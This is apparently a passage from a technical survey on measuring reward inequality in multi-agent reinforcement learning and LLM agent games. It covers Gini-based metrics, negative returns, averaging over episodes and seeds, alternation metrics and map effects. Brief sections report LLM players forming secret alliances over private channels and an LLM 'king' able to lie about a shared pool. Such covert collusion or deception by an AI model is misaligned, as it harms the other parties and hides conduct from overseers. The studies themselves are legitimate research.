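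A survey of Italian households shows why this helps. Between 1987 and 2014, the G of their financial capital gains rose from 0.88 to 3.38. The normalized index rose only from 0.75 to 0.88, while the ratio rose from 1.17 to 3.82. Most of the increase in G therefore came from a smaller net total, not from wider gaps relative to the sums that households gained and lost. De Battisti and colleagues left out the 2016 data because losses exceeded gains that year and they couldn't apply the Chen–Tsaur–Rhai correction.

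They also offer rules of thumb: drop negative values if they make up less than 1% of the data, set them to zero if they make up 1% to 5%, and otherwise use the normalized index. The rules are based on experience with surveys, and the first two rarely fit a simulation because one agent is 25% of a group of four and 8% of a group of twelve.

### Moving the zero point or reporting the gaps

Another option is to add a constant to every return until none is negative. The score then depends on the constant. Adding 10 to each return in (−10, 0, 10, 20) gives an E of 0.583, adding 20 gives 0.75, and adding 100 gives 0.94.

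Researchers who shift the returns assume that the new zero is meaningful. Setting the lowest return in each episode to zero treats the worst-off agent as if it had received nothing, whatever its actual return, and uses a different zero for every episode. Adding a fixed constant, such as the largest loss the rules allow, makes episodes of one game comparable. But that loss may be far larger than any that occurs, and adding it would then make almost any episode look equal. Twenty hits in Hughes and colleagues' Harvest take away 1,000 points, and adding 1,000 to each return in the example gives an E of 0.994.

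Leaving out the division avoids the problem of a zero total. The average gap is 12.5 points in every row of the earlier table, including the one with a total of zero. Measuring the absolute gap assumes that a gap of 10 points matters as much in a group that earned 20 as in a group that earned 2,000. It also assumes that a point means the same in every condition, because doubling the reward for an apple doubles the gap. Absolute gaps are therefore better suited to comparisons within one game than between games.

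Absolute measures of inequality are easier to interpret when the quantity has a natural scale. *CoRe-MARL* (2026) trains agents to redistribute supplies among centres, and measures each centre's service as the fraction of local demand it meets. Its equity measure is the average distance between each centre's fraction and the mean fraction. If two centres meet 60% and 80% of demand, the measure is 0.1, or 10 percentage points. It would be zero, the best possible value, even if no centre met any demand, so the agents' shared reward includes a penalty when total service falls below a threshold.

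For a game with fines, it may be clearer to calculate E from the apples alone and report the fines separately. In the opening example, that gives an E of 0.89 for the apples and a loss of 51 points for each agent. This assumes that readers care separately about who got the food and who was fined. If only one agent were fined, the E for apples would not reflect it, so listing the fines would be essential.

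### The minority game

Researchers encountered this problem in simulations well before the equality metric of 2017. In *Study Of The Wealth Inequality In The Minority Game* (2004), Ho, Chow and Chau examined a simple market model in which every player picks one of two sides each turn. Players on the smaller side gain 1 point and the others lose 1. Since the losers outnumber the winners, total wealth falls every turn.

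Some players have positive wealth and some negative, so Ho and colleagues used the Chen–Tsaur–Rhai index with Berrebi and Silber's completion. Raffinetti and colleagues restrict that index to positive totals, but the total in this game eventually becomes negative. Ho and colleagues' version still produces a number because it divides each player's wealth by the total. Dividing by a negative total turns losses into positive shares and gains into negative ones. The index therefore gives the same value for (−20, −10, 0, 10) as for (−10, 0, 10, 20), and effectively measures how unevenly the players share the losses.

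Each player starts with a few randomly assigned strategies and can never replace them. A strategy specifies which side to pick after each possible sequence of recent results, and the player uses whichever of its strategies would have done best so far. Ho and colleagues varied the number of possible strategies relative to the number the players held, and averaged the results over 500 runs.

Inequality was low when the players held many strategies relative to the number possible, because most of them had a good one and crowded onto it, so that it alternately won and lost. Inequality was also low when they held relatively few, and their choices were effectively random. It peaked when the number of strategies held was about equal to the number possible. Many players then had only poor strategies and kept losing, while others kept winning. This was also roughly where the players coordinated best,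 splitting most evenly between the two sides so that few possible wins were missed.

The index itself may cause part of that peak. When the sides are nearly even, gains almost cancel losses on each turn, and that alone pushes the Chen–Tsaur–Rhai index toward 1. But Ho and colleagues have separate evidence for their explanation, since the share of players stuck with a single strategy rises toward the same point. Also reporting the Raffinetti–Siletti–Vernizzi index would help show how much of the peak remains without the cancellation.

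### Totals close to zero

A total return at or near zero causes problems even when no return is negative. If four agents eat nothing, the formula gives 0/0. If one of them eats a single apple, E is 0.25, the same as for returns of (0, 0, 0, 100).

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulates fifty players on a network who contribute to local pools. The pools grow, and a rule distributes the proceeds. Resources can't fall below zero. When the rule was to divide each pool equally, players stopped contributing and average resources fell to almost nothing on all four types of network. Although the groups were about equally poor, the Gini coefficient ended near 0 on three types of network and near 1 on the fourth, where a very small number of players still had something.

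Oin and colleagues add a small constant ε to the mean in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which multiplies G by mean/(mean + ε). This factor is close to 1 when the mean is large, one half when the mean equals ε, and zero when nobody has anything, so a complete collapse counts as perfect equality. With ε = 0.01, the list (0, 0, 0, 0.04) would have a G of 0.375 instead of 0.75. When the mean is near ε, the score depends on the units of reward, since measuring the same resources in units a hundred times smaller would raise G to almost 0.75.

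The constant ε prevents a crash when the mean return is zero, but it does not make the result meaningful when some returns are negative. For example, the returns (−15, −5, 5, 15) have a mean of zero, and an ε of 0.01 gives G = 200/(2 × 16 × 0.01) = 625 and E = −624. A smaller ε would make these values more extreme.

Zeng and Rudzicz avoided small denominators by adding up each player's scores over all games before calculating E. When they checked single games, they excluded those with tiny totals. This prevents a few stray points from dominating the result, but it can also hide the games in which a group did worst. Readers therefore need to know how many games the researchers excluded and under which conditions those games occurred.

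## Single episodes, long runs and seeds: what is averaged, and when

Adding up each player's scores over all games before calculating E, as Zeng and Rudzicz did, keeps the denominator away from zero but changes what E measures. Suppose two agents play many episodes, and in each one the winner earns 10 and the other agent earns 0. If they take turns winning, E is 0.5 in every episode, the lowest value possible for two agents, so its average over episodes is also 0.5. But after an even number of episodes, both agents have earned the same total, so E calculated from their summed returns is 1. If the same agent wins every time, both methods give 0.5.

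The 2017 definition does not specify whether to calculate E before or after averaging over episodes. Perolat and colleagues include an expectation sign, which stands for an average over episodes, in their formulas for efficiency, sustainability and peace, but not in the one for E. Since a return covers a single episode, the most natural reading is to calculate E for each episode and then average the results. But a researcher who averages each agent's returns over 100 episodes and then puts those averages into the formula could also claim to follow the definition.

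### What summing does to the Gini coefficient

Summing can hide inequality but can't create it. Let Rᵢₖ be agent i's return in episode k, Tₖ the total return in that episode, and Dₖ the double sum of gaps. The episode's Gini coefficient is Gₖ = Dₖ/(2N Tₖ). For any two agents i and j,

|Σₖ (Rᵢₖ − Rⱼₖ)| ≤ Σₖ |Rᵢₖ − Rⱼₖ|,

because leads in opposite directions cancel on the left but not on the right. Adding this up over all pairs shows that the double sum of gaps for the summed returns is at most Σₖ Dₖ. Dividing by 2N times the grand total gives

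G of summed returns ≤ Σₖ Dₖ / (2N Σₖ Tₖ) = Σₖ Tₖ Gₖ / Σₖ Tₖ.

The right-hand side is the average of the episode Ginis, weighted by each episode's total return. If no return is negative, an episode in which nobody earns anything has no gaps between returns and a weight of zero, so its undefined G drops out. If fines make an episode's total negative, its weight is also negative, and the right-hand side is no longer a true average.

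The average of per-episode Ginis should be weighted by each episode's total reward. Suppose two agents earn (0, 100) in one episode and (1, 1) in the next. The Ginis are 0.5 and 0, so their plain average is 0.25. The summed returns are (1, 101), which have a Gini of 0.49, so summing seems to nearly double the inequality compared with the plain average. The weighted average is also 0.49, because almost all the reward came from the first episode.

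Shorrocks (1978), in *Income Stability in the United States*, gives a general version of this result that covers most common inequality indices. He was responding to studies that had compared inequality over one year with inequality over several, with contradictory results. In a sample of Delaware taxpayers from 1925 to 1936, the Gini rose when researchers started from the first year and added later ones, but fell when they started from the last year and added earlier ones, because inequality within the group had grown as its members aged. The same thing can happen with agents whose returns become less equal during training. Comparing the inequality of summed returns with the weighted average of inequality in the same episodes avoids the problem.

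### A measure of mobility

Shorrocks divides the Gini of the summed incomes by the weighted average of the yearly Ginis. The ratio, R, measures rigidity, and 1 − R measures mobility. R is 0 after an even number of episodes if two agents take turns winning, and 1 if the same agent always wins.

Most cases fall in between. If four agents earn (10, 20, 30, 40) in one episode and (20, 10, 40, 30) in the next, each episode has a Gini of 0.25. The summed returns, (30, 30, 70, 70), have a Gini of 0.2, so R is 0.8. The agents swapped places within the bottom and top halves, but none moved from one half to the other.

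Shorrocks applied the ratio to the earnings of American men between 1967 and 1975. Over the nine years, R was 0.94 for men in their forties at the start and 0.84 for men in their twenties. A single year's Gini therefore overstated longer-run inequality only slightly among the older men, and more among the younger ones.

With the Gini coefficient, R falls below 1 only if agents change rank. If the agents earn (10, 20, 30, 40) and then (0, 0, 0, 100), their shares change a great deal, but no agent overtakes another. The summed returns have a Gini of 0.5, which is also the weighted average of the two separate Ginis, so R is 1. Shorrocks therefore also used indices for which R is 1 only if all relative incomes stay fixed. One of them, the squared coefficient of variation (the variance divided by the square of the mean), gave an R of 0.69 instead of 0.84 for the men in their twenties.

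R also depends on how many periods the researcher adds up, and Shorrocks suggests plotting it against that number. If people differ in their long-run incomes and also have independent good and bad years, the curve drops quickly and then flattens. When inequality is measured by the squared coefficient of variation, about half of the eventual drop has happened after two periods and two-thirds after three. If everybody has the same long-run income, the curve keeps falling towards zero. In a simulation, this curve could help separate lasting differences between agents from luck in individual episodes.

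The choice of period over which to average returns is partly an ethical question. Shorrocks notes that the prospect of a higher income later may be little comfort to people who are poor now and can't borrow against it. Agents in Harvest similarly can't carry apples from one episode into the next. An agent that collects almost no apples in half the episodes and many in the others has a good average, but whether to use that average depends on why the researcher is measuring equality.

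### Early leaders

Perolat and colleagues checked whether the same agent stayed ahead in Harvest. They trained twelve agents together on each of four maps, picked the agent that earned the most in the first 1,000 episodes, and followed its reward through the rest of training. If they had instead picked the agent with the highest reward over the whole of training, they would have found a "leader" even among agents that differed only by luck.

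Two of the maps had walled regions with a single entrance each, which an agent could defend. On both, the first agent to learn how to keep the others out took most of the reward for a long time. On the map with four equally rich regions, it eventually lost its advantage. On the other, apples in one region grew closer together and so regrew faster, and the other agents never caught up. This is probably because latecomers can also learn to defend a region, but only one agent at a time can hold the best one. On the two maps where it was harder to keep others out, learning first gave no such advantage.

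Following one agent doesn't show what happened to the other eleven. After the early leader lost its advantage, another agent could have permanently taken its place, several could have taken turns leading, or the returns could have evened out. Calculating E for each late episode, and R over all of them, would distinguish these cases. E would be high if the returns had evened out. If E stayed low, an R near 1 would indicate a new permanent leader, and a low R would indicate that several agents took turns.

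### Averaging over seeds

Suppose a researcher trains a group of four agents with each of four seeds. In each seed, one agent learns to exclude the others and earns 100 while they earn 0. The agent that earns 100 is agent 1 in the first seed, agent 2 in the second, and so on. E is 0.25 in every seed. But if the researcher averages the returns by agent number before computing E, the averages are (25, 25, 25, 25) and E is 1, although every run ended in a monopoly.

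Averaging over seeds can make agents' returns look equal, just as averaging over episodes does when agents take turns, even if no agents took turns. Within one run, agent 3 is a single learner, so its good episodes make up for its bad ones. The agents numbered 3 in different seeds usually have only the number in common, so a high return for one doesn't make up for a low return for another. A chart with one bar per agent, averaged over seeds, has the same problem, because bars of equal height can come from equal groups or from monopolies with different winners.

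The solution is to calculate E within each seed and then average the scores. Researchers who want to show the returns can sort them within each seed before averaging, so that the highest returns are averaged together, the second highest together, and so on. In the example, this gives (0, 0, 0, 100). Because the ranks are in the same order in every seed, one agent's lead in one seed doesn't cancel another agent's lead in a different seed, and the Gini of the sorted averages is exactly the weighted average of the seeds' Ginis.

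Averaging by agent number makes sense when the number stands for a real difference between agents, such as a starting position or an ability. In one of Perolat and colleagues' experiments, only one of the twelve agents could fire the time-out beam. That agent controlled a territory and collected more apples than the others. Averaging its returns across seeds would show the advantage of having the beam, because the agent had the same role in every run.

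The number of seeds also largely determines how certain the result is. Episodes from one run share the same trained agents, so even a thousand of them provide little information about what another training run would produce. A reasonable procedure is to calculate one E per seed, from many episodes at the end of training, and treat these scores as the data.

Suppose five seeds score 0.82, 0.85, 0.79, 0.84 and 0.35. The mean is 0.73 and the standard deviation is 0.21. The usual 95% confidence interval for five values is the mean plus or minus 2.78 × 0.21/√5, or about 0.73 ± 0.27. Treating 100 similar episodes from each seed as 500 independent results would shrink the interval to about ± 0.02, which is far too narrow.

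Even the wider interval is approximate, because the formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and these don't. Resampling whole seeds (the bootstrap) drops that assumption but tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are only five seeds. It is therefore worth showing every score and stating how many seeds, if any, the researchers excluded. Here, the mean of 0.73 describes none of the runs, since four were fairly equal and one was very unequal. Perolat and colleagues likewise plotted the distribution of E over their runs on each map.

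### When each agent gets its turn

Once a researcher has summed the returns, E and R don't depend on the order in which the agents earned them. If agent A wins 50 episodes and then agent B wins 50, the summed E is 1 and R is 0, the same as when they take turns, although B waits 50 episodes for its first reward.

*The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) proposes six alternation metrics that take order into account. The metrics build on a master's thesis, *Study of Turn-Taking Coordination for n-agents* (Papadopoulos, 2020). The benchmark is Perfect Alternation, in which each of n agents wins exactly once in every n consecutive episodes. Each metric slides a window of n episodes along the record, scores each window from 0 to 1, and averages the scores.

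The main metric, CALT, gives a window the score

(f/τ)² × Σ(n − Y) / (n(n − 1)).

f is the number of different agents that reached the prize during the window, τ is the total number of arrivals, and Y is the number of agents that arrived in a given episode. The sum runs over the n episodes in the window. The first factor falls when the same agents keep arriving, and the second falls when several arrive at once. For example, suppose there are three agents, and B wins the first episode, C wins the second, and A and B tie in the third. All three agents reached the prize, with four arrivals in total, so the first factor is (3/4)² = 0.5625. The second is (2 + 2 + 1)/6 = 0.833, and the score is 0.469. Stricter versions give credit only for wins without a tie, or only to agents with exactly one such win in the window.

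For two agents and eight episodes without ties, the measures compare as follows:

| Winners | Average E per episode | E of summed returns | CALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B A B A B A B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A B B A A B B A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 |
| A A A A B B B B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.36 |
| A A A A A A A A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The second row is debatable. Each agent wins once in every successive pair of episodes, so they have equal wins after each pair, as in the first row. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that this sequence is also envy-free at those points. They treat strict rotation as the most regular of the fair arrangements.

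The metrics were tested on the Honey-Jar Game, in which agents race to a single jar. An agent that gets there alone earns 100 points. If some but not all of the agents arrive together, each of them earns a small fixed amount. If all the agents arrive together, nobody earns anything. The agents used Q-learning, in which each agent keeps a running estimate of how much reward an action will eventually bring.

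Papadopoulos and colleagues trained groups of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 10 agents, and at every size the trained agents scored lower on CALT than agents that moved at random. With five agents, the scores were 0.06 for trained agents and 0.24 for random ones. Yet the lowest return among the five trained agents was 96% of the highest, which would normally suggest that they shared the jar well. CALT rose early in training, while the agents were still trying random moves, and fell as they settled into fixed habits. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that these learners can't connect letting another agent win now with winning several episodes later.

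The contrast is partly due to the chosen fairness measure, the lowest total payoff divided by the highest, which leaves out agents that earned nothing. E would include those agents, though it would still ignore the order of wins. The result also comes from one family of games and one set of learning settings. In a check with three agents, a neural-network version did no better.

Alternation metrics require a winner in each episode, and Harvest has no defined winner. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest counting the agent with the highest reward as the winner. That would make the metrics usable in more games, but a win by one apple would count as much as a win by a hundred.

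### Equal chances and equal outcomes

An older argument about lotteries also concerns whether to average before or after measuring equality. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, criticized John Harsanyi's derivation of utilitarianism, the view that social welfare is the sum of individual welfare. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, describe Diamond's example. A government has one indivisible good and two people, A and B, with equal claims to it. It can give the good to A, or it can flip a fair coin to decide who gets it. One person gets the good either way, and the government doesn't mind which, so Harsanyi's axioms make the two policies equally good. Diamond held that the coin flip is better because it gives B a fair chance.

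When E is calculated from expected returns, it is higher for the coin flip, which matches Diamond's view. The coin flip gives each person an expected return of 0.5, so E is 1, while giving the good to A makes E 0.5. Calculating E for each outcome and then averaging gives 0.5 for both policies.

The same distinction applies to seeds. If identical agents start training in equivalent positions, each has the same chance of becoming dominant. Averaging returns by agent number over many seeds therefore measures how equal their chances were. It is a mistake to present the result as a measure of how equally the agents in any run shared the reward.

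Harsanyi had two objections to Diamond. The first was that if a coin flip between A and B makes things fairer, the government should flip again after A wins, and so on forever. Epstein and Segal reply that B has had a fair chance after the first flip, so the two claims are no longer equal, and a government that respects its own procedure will give A the good. Harsanyi also asked why an official lottery should be fairer than the natural lottery of birth and life history. Epstein and Segal answer that their argument supports a lottery only when society is indifferent between the outcomes. After the natural lottery, society may no longer be indifferent, and a second lottery may not help.

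Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, offers a different defence of judging by outcomes. An impartial observer who already knew how the coin would land would see one winner and one loser under either policy, and wouldn't care who they were. He argues that an evaluator who doesn't know the result therefore has no reason to judge differently. He compares the coin flip to a device with the winner's name already written on it where nobody can read it. A simulation comes close to being such a device, because the seed usually fixes every random number before the first step. Fleurbaey suspects that people prefer the coin partly because they wonder how the government chose A. If an earlier coin flip had chosen A, the two policies would seem much more alike.

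He also compares three policies, each with two equally likely outcomes. The averages in the table weight each outcome by its total return, so the outcome in which nobody gets anything has zero weight.

| Policy | Possible returns of A and B | E of expected returns | Average E of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always wins | (1, 0) or (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One of the two wins | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
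| Both win or both lose | (1, 1) or (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Fleurbaey says that the first policy is intuitively the worst and the third is the best. Averaging the two ways of calculating E gives this full ranking, with scores of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, but neither does so alone. *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* (1997) describes a family of indices that includes this average. Chew and Sagi (2012) derive another measure that can favour lotteries over unfair allocations and also favour certain equality over equality in expectation.

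In a later paper, *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) objects that such mixtures combine the faults of both approaches. Judging by chances alone can mean approving a change that is certain to turn out badly. He imagines a change in climate that will either help high latitudes and harm low ones or do the reverse. Either way, well-being ends up much less equally distributed, but judged by chances alone, the change counts as harmless if nobody's expected well-being falls. Some versions of judging by outcomes override people's own attitudes to risk, even when everybody is sure to share the same fate.

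Another reply to Diamond is to include the lottery in the description of the outcome. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, use the example of two patients who need the same kidney. Losing a fair draw and being passed over without a draw could count as different outcomes, even though the patient gets no kidney in either case. Preferring a lottery would then be consistent with judging by outcomes. They point out, however, that someone still has to work out how to describe the outcomes without contradiction. E doesn't reflect this difference, because the patient's return is 0 either way.

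## How measured inequality changes with the map and the game

The same learning method can produce nearly equal returns on one map and very unequal ones on another. Perolat and colleagues moved the walls in Harvest and measured the effect with the equality metric, E. Later studies changed the tax rules, the communication channels or the powers of one player, and found that each change also affected E. Researchers can therefore use E to measure how a change in the environment affects equality, but scores from different environments are hard to compare.

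### Four Harvest maps

Perolat and colleagues first tested whether agents could learn to exclude others, in the experiment mentioned earlier where only one of twelve agents had the time-out beam. That agent stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others and generally kept a healthy stock of apples there. The other eleven had most of the map to themselves but generally depleted its apples. The gap in returns therefore came from both the one agent's good harvest and the others' poor one.

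Some inequality was to be expected in that experiment, because one agent had a weapon that the others lacked. In the next one, all twelve agents had the beam and the maps differed instead. Each map was based on the same four regions:

| Map | Entrances to each region | Apples | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | one | same layout in three of the maps | lower |
| Extra entrances | three | as in the basic map | higher |
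| No interior walls | open on all sides | as in the basic map | higher |
| One richer region | one | closer together in the top-left region | lower |

Easier exclusion led to lower equality. Perolat and colleagues published the E scores only as a plot of the runs on each map, which shows the direction of the effect clearly but doesn't give exact values.

In the standard version of the game, the beam reaches 20 squares ahead and is 5 squares wide, so an agent facing a single entrance can cover it from one spot. With three entrances, an agent guarding one leaves the other two open.

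An agent that controls a region also has a reason to harvest slowly, since the apples it leaves will still be there later and will help other apples regrow. The agents it shuts out have to crowd into the remaining regions, where harvesting slowly doesn't benefit them and the apples run out sooner.

A formula shows how much this can lower E. If a fraction p of the agents share a fraction s of the total equally, and the other agents share the rest equally, G is s − p. Suppose one of twelve agents holds one of four equally productive regions and the other eleven share the other three equally. Then G is 0.25 − 0.083 = 0.167, and E is 0.83. If overcrowding halves the harvest in those three regions, the owner's share of the total rises to 40% and E falls to 0.68, even though the owner's harvest hasn't changed. If each region has one owner and the remaining eight agents get nothing, E is 0.33.

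Comparing the first three maps is a good test of the walls' effect, because those maps have the same number and arrangement of apples. The fourth map also changes how fast apples grow in one region, so comparisons with it don't isolate the effect of the walls.

In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of multi-agent test games, one player can defend a room of apples in "Commons Harvest: Closed", while defending one in "Commons Harvest: Partnership" takes two. The collection's documentation makes the same remarks about exclusion and inequality for both games, but the number of defenders affects E. If two agents share each of four regions equally and the other four agents get nothing, E is 0.67, twice the score with one owner per region. The score is higher because a room is hard to defend alone, and the owners aren't necessarily more willing to share with outsiders.

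A low E on such maps isn't always a sign of greed. In some Melting Pot test scenarios, outsiders harvest unsustainably if they get in, so keeping them out also protects the apples.

### Taxes on different maps

Zheng and colleagues varied both the map and the rules for sharing in the AI Economist, the trading and house-building simulation described earlier. An episode has ten tax periods, and at the end of each one the government divides the revenue equally among the agents.

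A flat tax of 40% on incomes of (10, 20, 30, 40) raises 40 coins, and each agent gets 10 of them back. If nobody changes their behaviour, the incomes become (16, 22, 28, 34). The total is still 100, but every gap between incomes is 40% smaller, so G falls from 0.25 to 0.15. In the simulation, agents do change their behaviour, because a tax makes work less worthwhile.

In the first version, from 2020, Zheng and colleagues used one map with four agents and compared four systems:

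- a free market with no taxes
- the US federal income tax schedule of 2018
- a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets rates from the income distribution and from how strongly incomes respond to taxes
- a tax policy that a neural network learned while the agents were learning too

Compared with the free market, the learned policy raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity, the total number of coins earned, by 11%. Equality multiplied by productivity, the score the policy was meant to maximize, therefore rose by about 31%. This score was 16% higher than under the Saez tax. Zheng and colleagues also tried redistributing all income, which made the agents almost perfectly equal but very unproductive.

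Open-Quadrant, one of two layouts in the expanded 2022 version, has four connected areas with different resources. Zheng and colleagues ran it with four agents in a world of 25 by 25 squares and with ten agents in one of 40 by 40, which kept the space per agent at about 160 squares. Compared with the Saez tax, the learned policy raised the product of equality and productivity by more than 12% with four agents and by 8.6% with ten.

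The drop from 16% in 2020 to 12% in 2022 doesn't mean that the learned policy got worse, because the Saez tax had also improved. The Saez formula needs an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to taxes. The 2020 version calculated this from the agents' recent incomes and tax rates. In the later work, Zheng and colleagues tried many values and kept the one that gave the best results. The best value in the four-agent world was about 3, while a standard regression gave 0.87. The starting positions also changed, from random to fixed by skill.

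The second layout, Split-World, is more useful for studying how a map creates advantages. Impassable water divides it into a top half with wood and stone and a bottom half with only stone. A house requires both, so builders in the bottom half have to buy their wood. Four scenarios, each with ten agents, differed only in who started at the top. The three most skilled builders started there in one scenario, the three least skilled in another, and two from the middle of the skill range in a third.

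Outcomes differed between the scenarios even without taxes. In every scenario, the free market had the highest productivity and the lowest equality. The learned policy always had the highest product of equality and productivity, though its lead over the US schedule was not statistically significant in the scenario with two middle-ranked agents at the top. The equality and productivity scores under each tax appear only in charts, as they do for the Harvest maps. For Open-Quadrant with four agents, Zheng and colleagues state that equality was at least 9% higher under the learned policy than under any alternative.

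The ranking of the other taxes depended on the setting. The US schedule often beat the Saez tax on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents. But the Saez tax always did better on a second measure, which averages the agents' utilities and gives more weight to those with low incomes. The median distance between two sets of learned tax rates was 0.57 between settings, compared with 0.15 between repeated runs in one setting. A conclusion about which tax is best for equality may therefore hold only for the map where the taxes were compared.

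Agents' responses to each other make the effect of a tax harder to predict. With four agents, a higher rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins directly affected only the most skilled builder. That agent then bought less wood and stone, and prices fell. The two least skilled agents, who relied on selling materials, earned less from trade, which offset some of their gain from redistribution.

The equality scores in these experiments are fairly reliable as averages. In the 2021 preprint of the expanded version, Zheng and colleagues averaged each run's score over its last 3,000 episodes, then across ten runs for Open-Quadrant and five for Split-World. But the scores measure equality of coins, which is not the same as equality of returns, because an agent's reward also falls with the labour it does. The most skilled builder earned the most coins and also did the most work.

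### Secret alliances

Changing the rules of communication can affect equality even if the map stays the same. For the secret tools described earlier, Zeng and Rudzicz report these equality scores in Cleanup and in Liar's Bar, their bluffing card game, each with four players:

| Game | No secret tool | Private channel | Secret advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar | 0.741 | 0.595 | 0.694 |
| Cleanup | 0.937 | 0.670 | 0.786 |

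The formula s − p can be used to convert these values of E into shares of the reward. If the two allies earned the same as each other, and so did the two outsiders, the allies would have 83% of the reward at an E of 0.670 and about 90% at an E of 0.595.

The scores probably understate the effect of the tools, because they are calculated from cumulative scores that include games played before the pairs had the tools. In Liar's Bar, the pairs got the tools at game 20 of 50. In Cleanup, they got the channel at game 5 of 20 and the advice at game 10, which may partly explain why the advice lowered equality less. The experiments used only three seeds. The players were small open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and stronger models may behave differently.

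### Bosses and kings

Unequal power can also lower E, as it does in Borah's shared-pool game. The pool starts at $120, and four players draw on it for up to twelve rounds. Each player can normally take up to $30 per round. If less than $12 is left after a round, the pool collapses and the game ends. Otherwise, the remaining money doubles, up to $120.

Borah compared four versions of the game. In the first, all players have equal power and choose at the same time. In the second, a "boss" chooses after seeing what the others took. In the third, a "king" also chooses last but can take everything that remains. In the fourth, the king also tells the other players, the "peasants", how large the pool is, and can lie about it.

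The table gives equality first and total payoff second, averaged over five runs, for four of the models:

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.996 / 1,052 | 0.993 / 1,083 | 0.960 / 953 | 0.874 / 640 |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 / 925 | 0.938 / 942 | 0.952 / 185 | 0.876 / 178 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.999 / 1,032 | 0.932 / 195 | 0.653 / 42 | 0.551 / 46 |
| o4-mini | 0.978 / 611 | 0.931 / 312 | 0.930 / 54 | 0.885 / 49 |

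Across the six models from 2024 and 2025 in the main comparison, equality fell by an average of 4% with a boss, 11% with a king and 21% with a king who could lie. The names of the roles don't seem to have caused the drop. When Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels, GPT-4o-mini still exhausted the pool in all five runs and GPT-4o preserved it in all five.

E stayed high even when the shared resource collapsed. With GPT-5, introducing a king cut the total payoff by 80%, from 925 to 185, but E was still 0.952. With a boss, the total payoff didn't fall and E was 0.938. The difference between the two E scores is within the margin of error.

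Part of the reason is the payoff formula. Each player earns a third of a point for every dollar they take and a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool. Suppose the peasants take nothing and the king takes $60, leaving $60 in the pool. The king earns 20 points for the money taken, and all four players earn 15 for the money left. The payoffs are (15, 15, 15, 35), with an E of 0.81. If E were calculated only from the money taken, it would be 0.25. The shared payment raises E in the same way as the survival bonus discussed earlier.

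How much the peasants take explains the rest. GPT-4o-mini's king took an average of $72.60 in the first round, and the pool collapsed immediately. The king earned about 25 points and each peasant fewer than 6, which gives the low equality score of 0.653. With o4-mini, the pool collapsed almost as quickly, but the king took only $28.80 in the first round and the peasants took more than a sustainable share in every round, so payoffs were fairly equal. Total payoffs were similarly low for the two models, at 42 and 54, and o4-mini's higher E reflects a more even division of the money.

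### Scarcity and luck

The amount available to share can also raise or lower E. *Emergent poverty traps and inequality at multiple levels impedes social mobility* (2024) describes a simulated economy with three kinds of outcome. When all agents ended up poor or all ended up rich, the Gini coefficient was typically very low. When only some became rich, it was generally above 0.8. A few of the poor populations were exceptions, which is unsurprising because small differences can have a large effect on G when the total is low.

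Scarcity also makes luck more important. Suppose agents are equally good at finding apples, and each finds an average of m apples per episode purely at random. The number an agent finds then follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The difference between two independent agents has a variance of 2m. For a bell curve with that variance, the average size of the difference is 2√(m/π), and the Poisson distribution is close to a bell curve unless m is small. Dividing by twice the mean gives

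corrected G ≈ 2√(m/π) / 2m = 1/√(πm).

The same approximation holds if a fixed number of apples goes to agents at random, one apple at a time. To get the uncorrected G, multiply by (N − 1)/N. Equal agents would then score as follows from luck alone:

| Average apples per agent | Corrected G | Corrected E | Uncorrected E, 4 agents | Uncorrected E, 12 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.178 | 0.822 | 0.866 | 0.836 |
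| 25 | 0.113 | 0.887 | 0.915 | 0.897 |
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.944 | 0.958 | 0.948 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.987 | 0.984 |

If twelve identical agents moved from a map with 100 apples per agent to one with 10 per agent, luck alone would lower E from about 0.95 to 0.84, without any exclusion, greed or differences in ability. By contrast, the returns (10, 20, 30, 40) have a mean of 25 and a corrected G of 0.333, which is about three times the inequality that luck alone would typically produce.

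The number of apples in the formula, m, has to match the number used to calculate E. If agents find 10 apples per episode and the researcher sums the apples over 100 episodes, m is 1,000 and luck lowers E by less than 0.02. If the researcher calculates E for each episode and then averages the scores, m is still 10, however many episodes there are.

Real differences between agents add to the effect of luck, but the two Gini coefficients don't simply add up. If both kinds of variation roughly follow bell curves and are independent, their squares add:

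G² ≈ G²(luck) + G²(lasting differences).

Suppose the agents' expected returns have a corrected G of 0.10 on two maps. The measured G is about 0.115 on the map with 100 apples per agent and about 0.204 on the map with 10 per agent. E is therefore 0.885 on the first map and 0.796 on the second, even though the lasting differences are equally large on both. Researchers can also solve this formula for the lasting differences to estimate them, preferably from an average over many episodes, because a single episode may happen to be more equal than expected from luck alone.

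The formula probably underestimates luck in Harvest, where apples grow in patches. If an agent finds five apples at a time, 100 apples come from only 20 finds, and the corrected G rises from 0.056 to 0.126. Agents also get in each other's way. To account for this, researchers can build a simulated baseline by putting copies of one trained agent on the map, shuffling their starting positions, and measuring E over many episodes. Comparing runs with and without the beam would help show how much inequality comes from exclusion, although disabling the beam may also change how many apples survive.

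This baseline doesn't account for luck during training. An agent that happens to be the first to learn how to guard an entrance may keep its advantage for thousands of episodes. The formula would then count this advantage as a lasting difference, even if all the agents started with the same abilities.

### Putting scores from different maps on one scale

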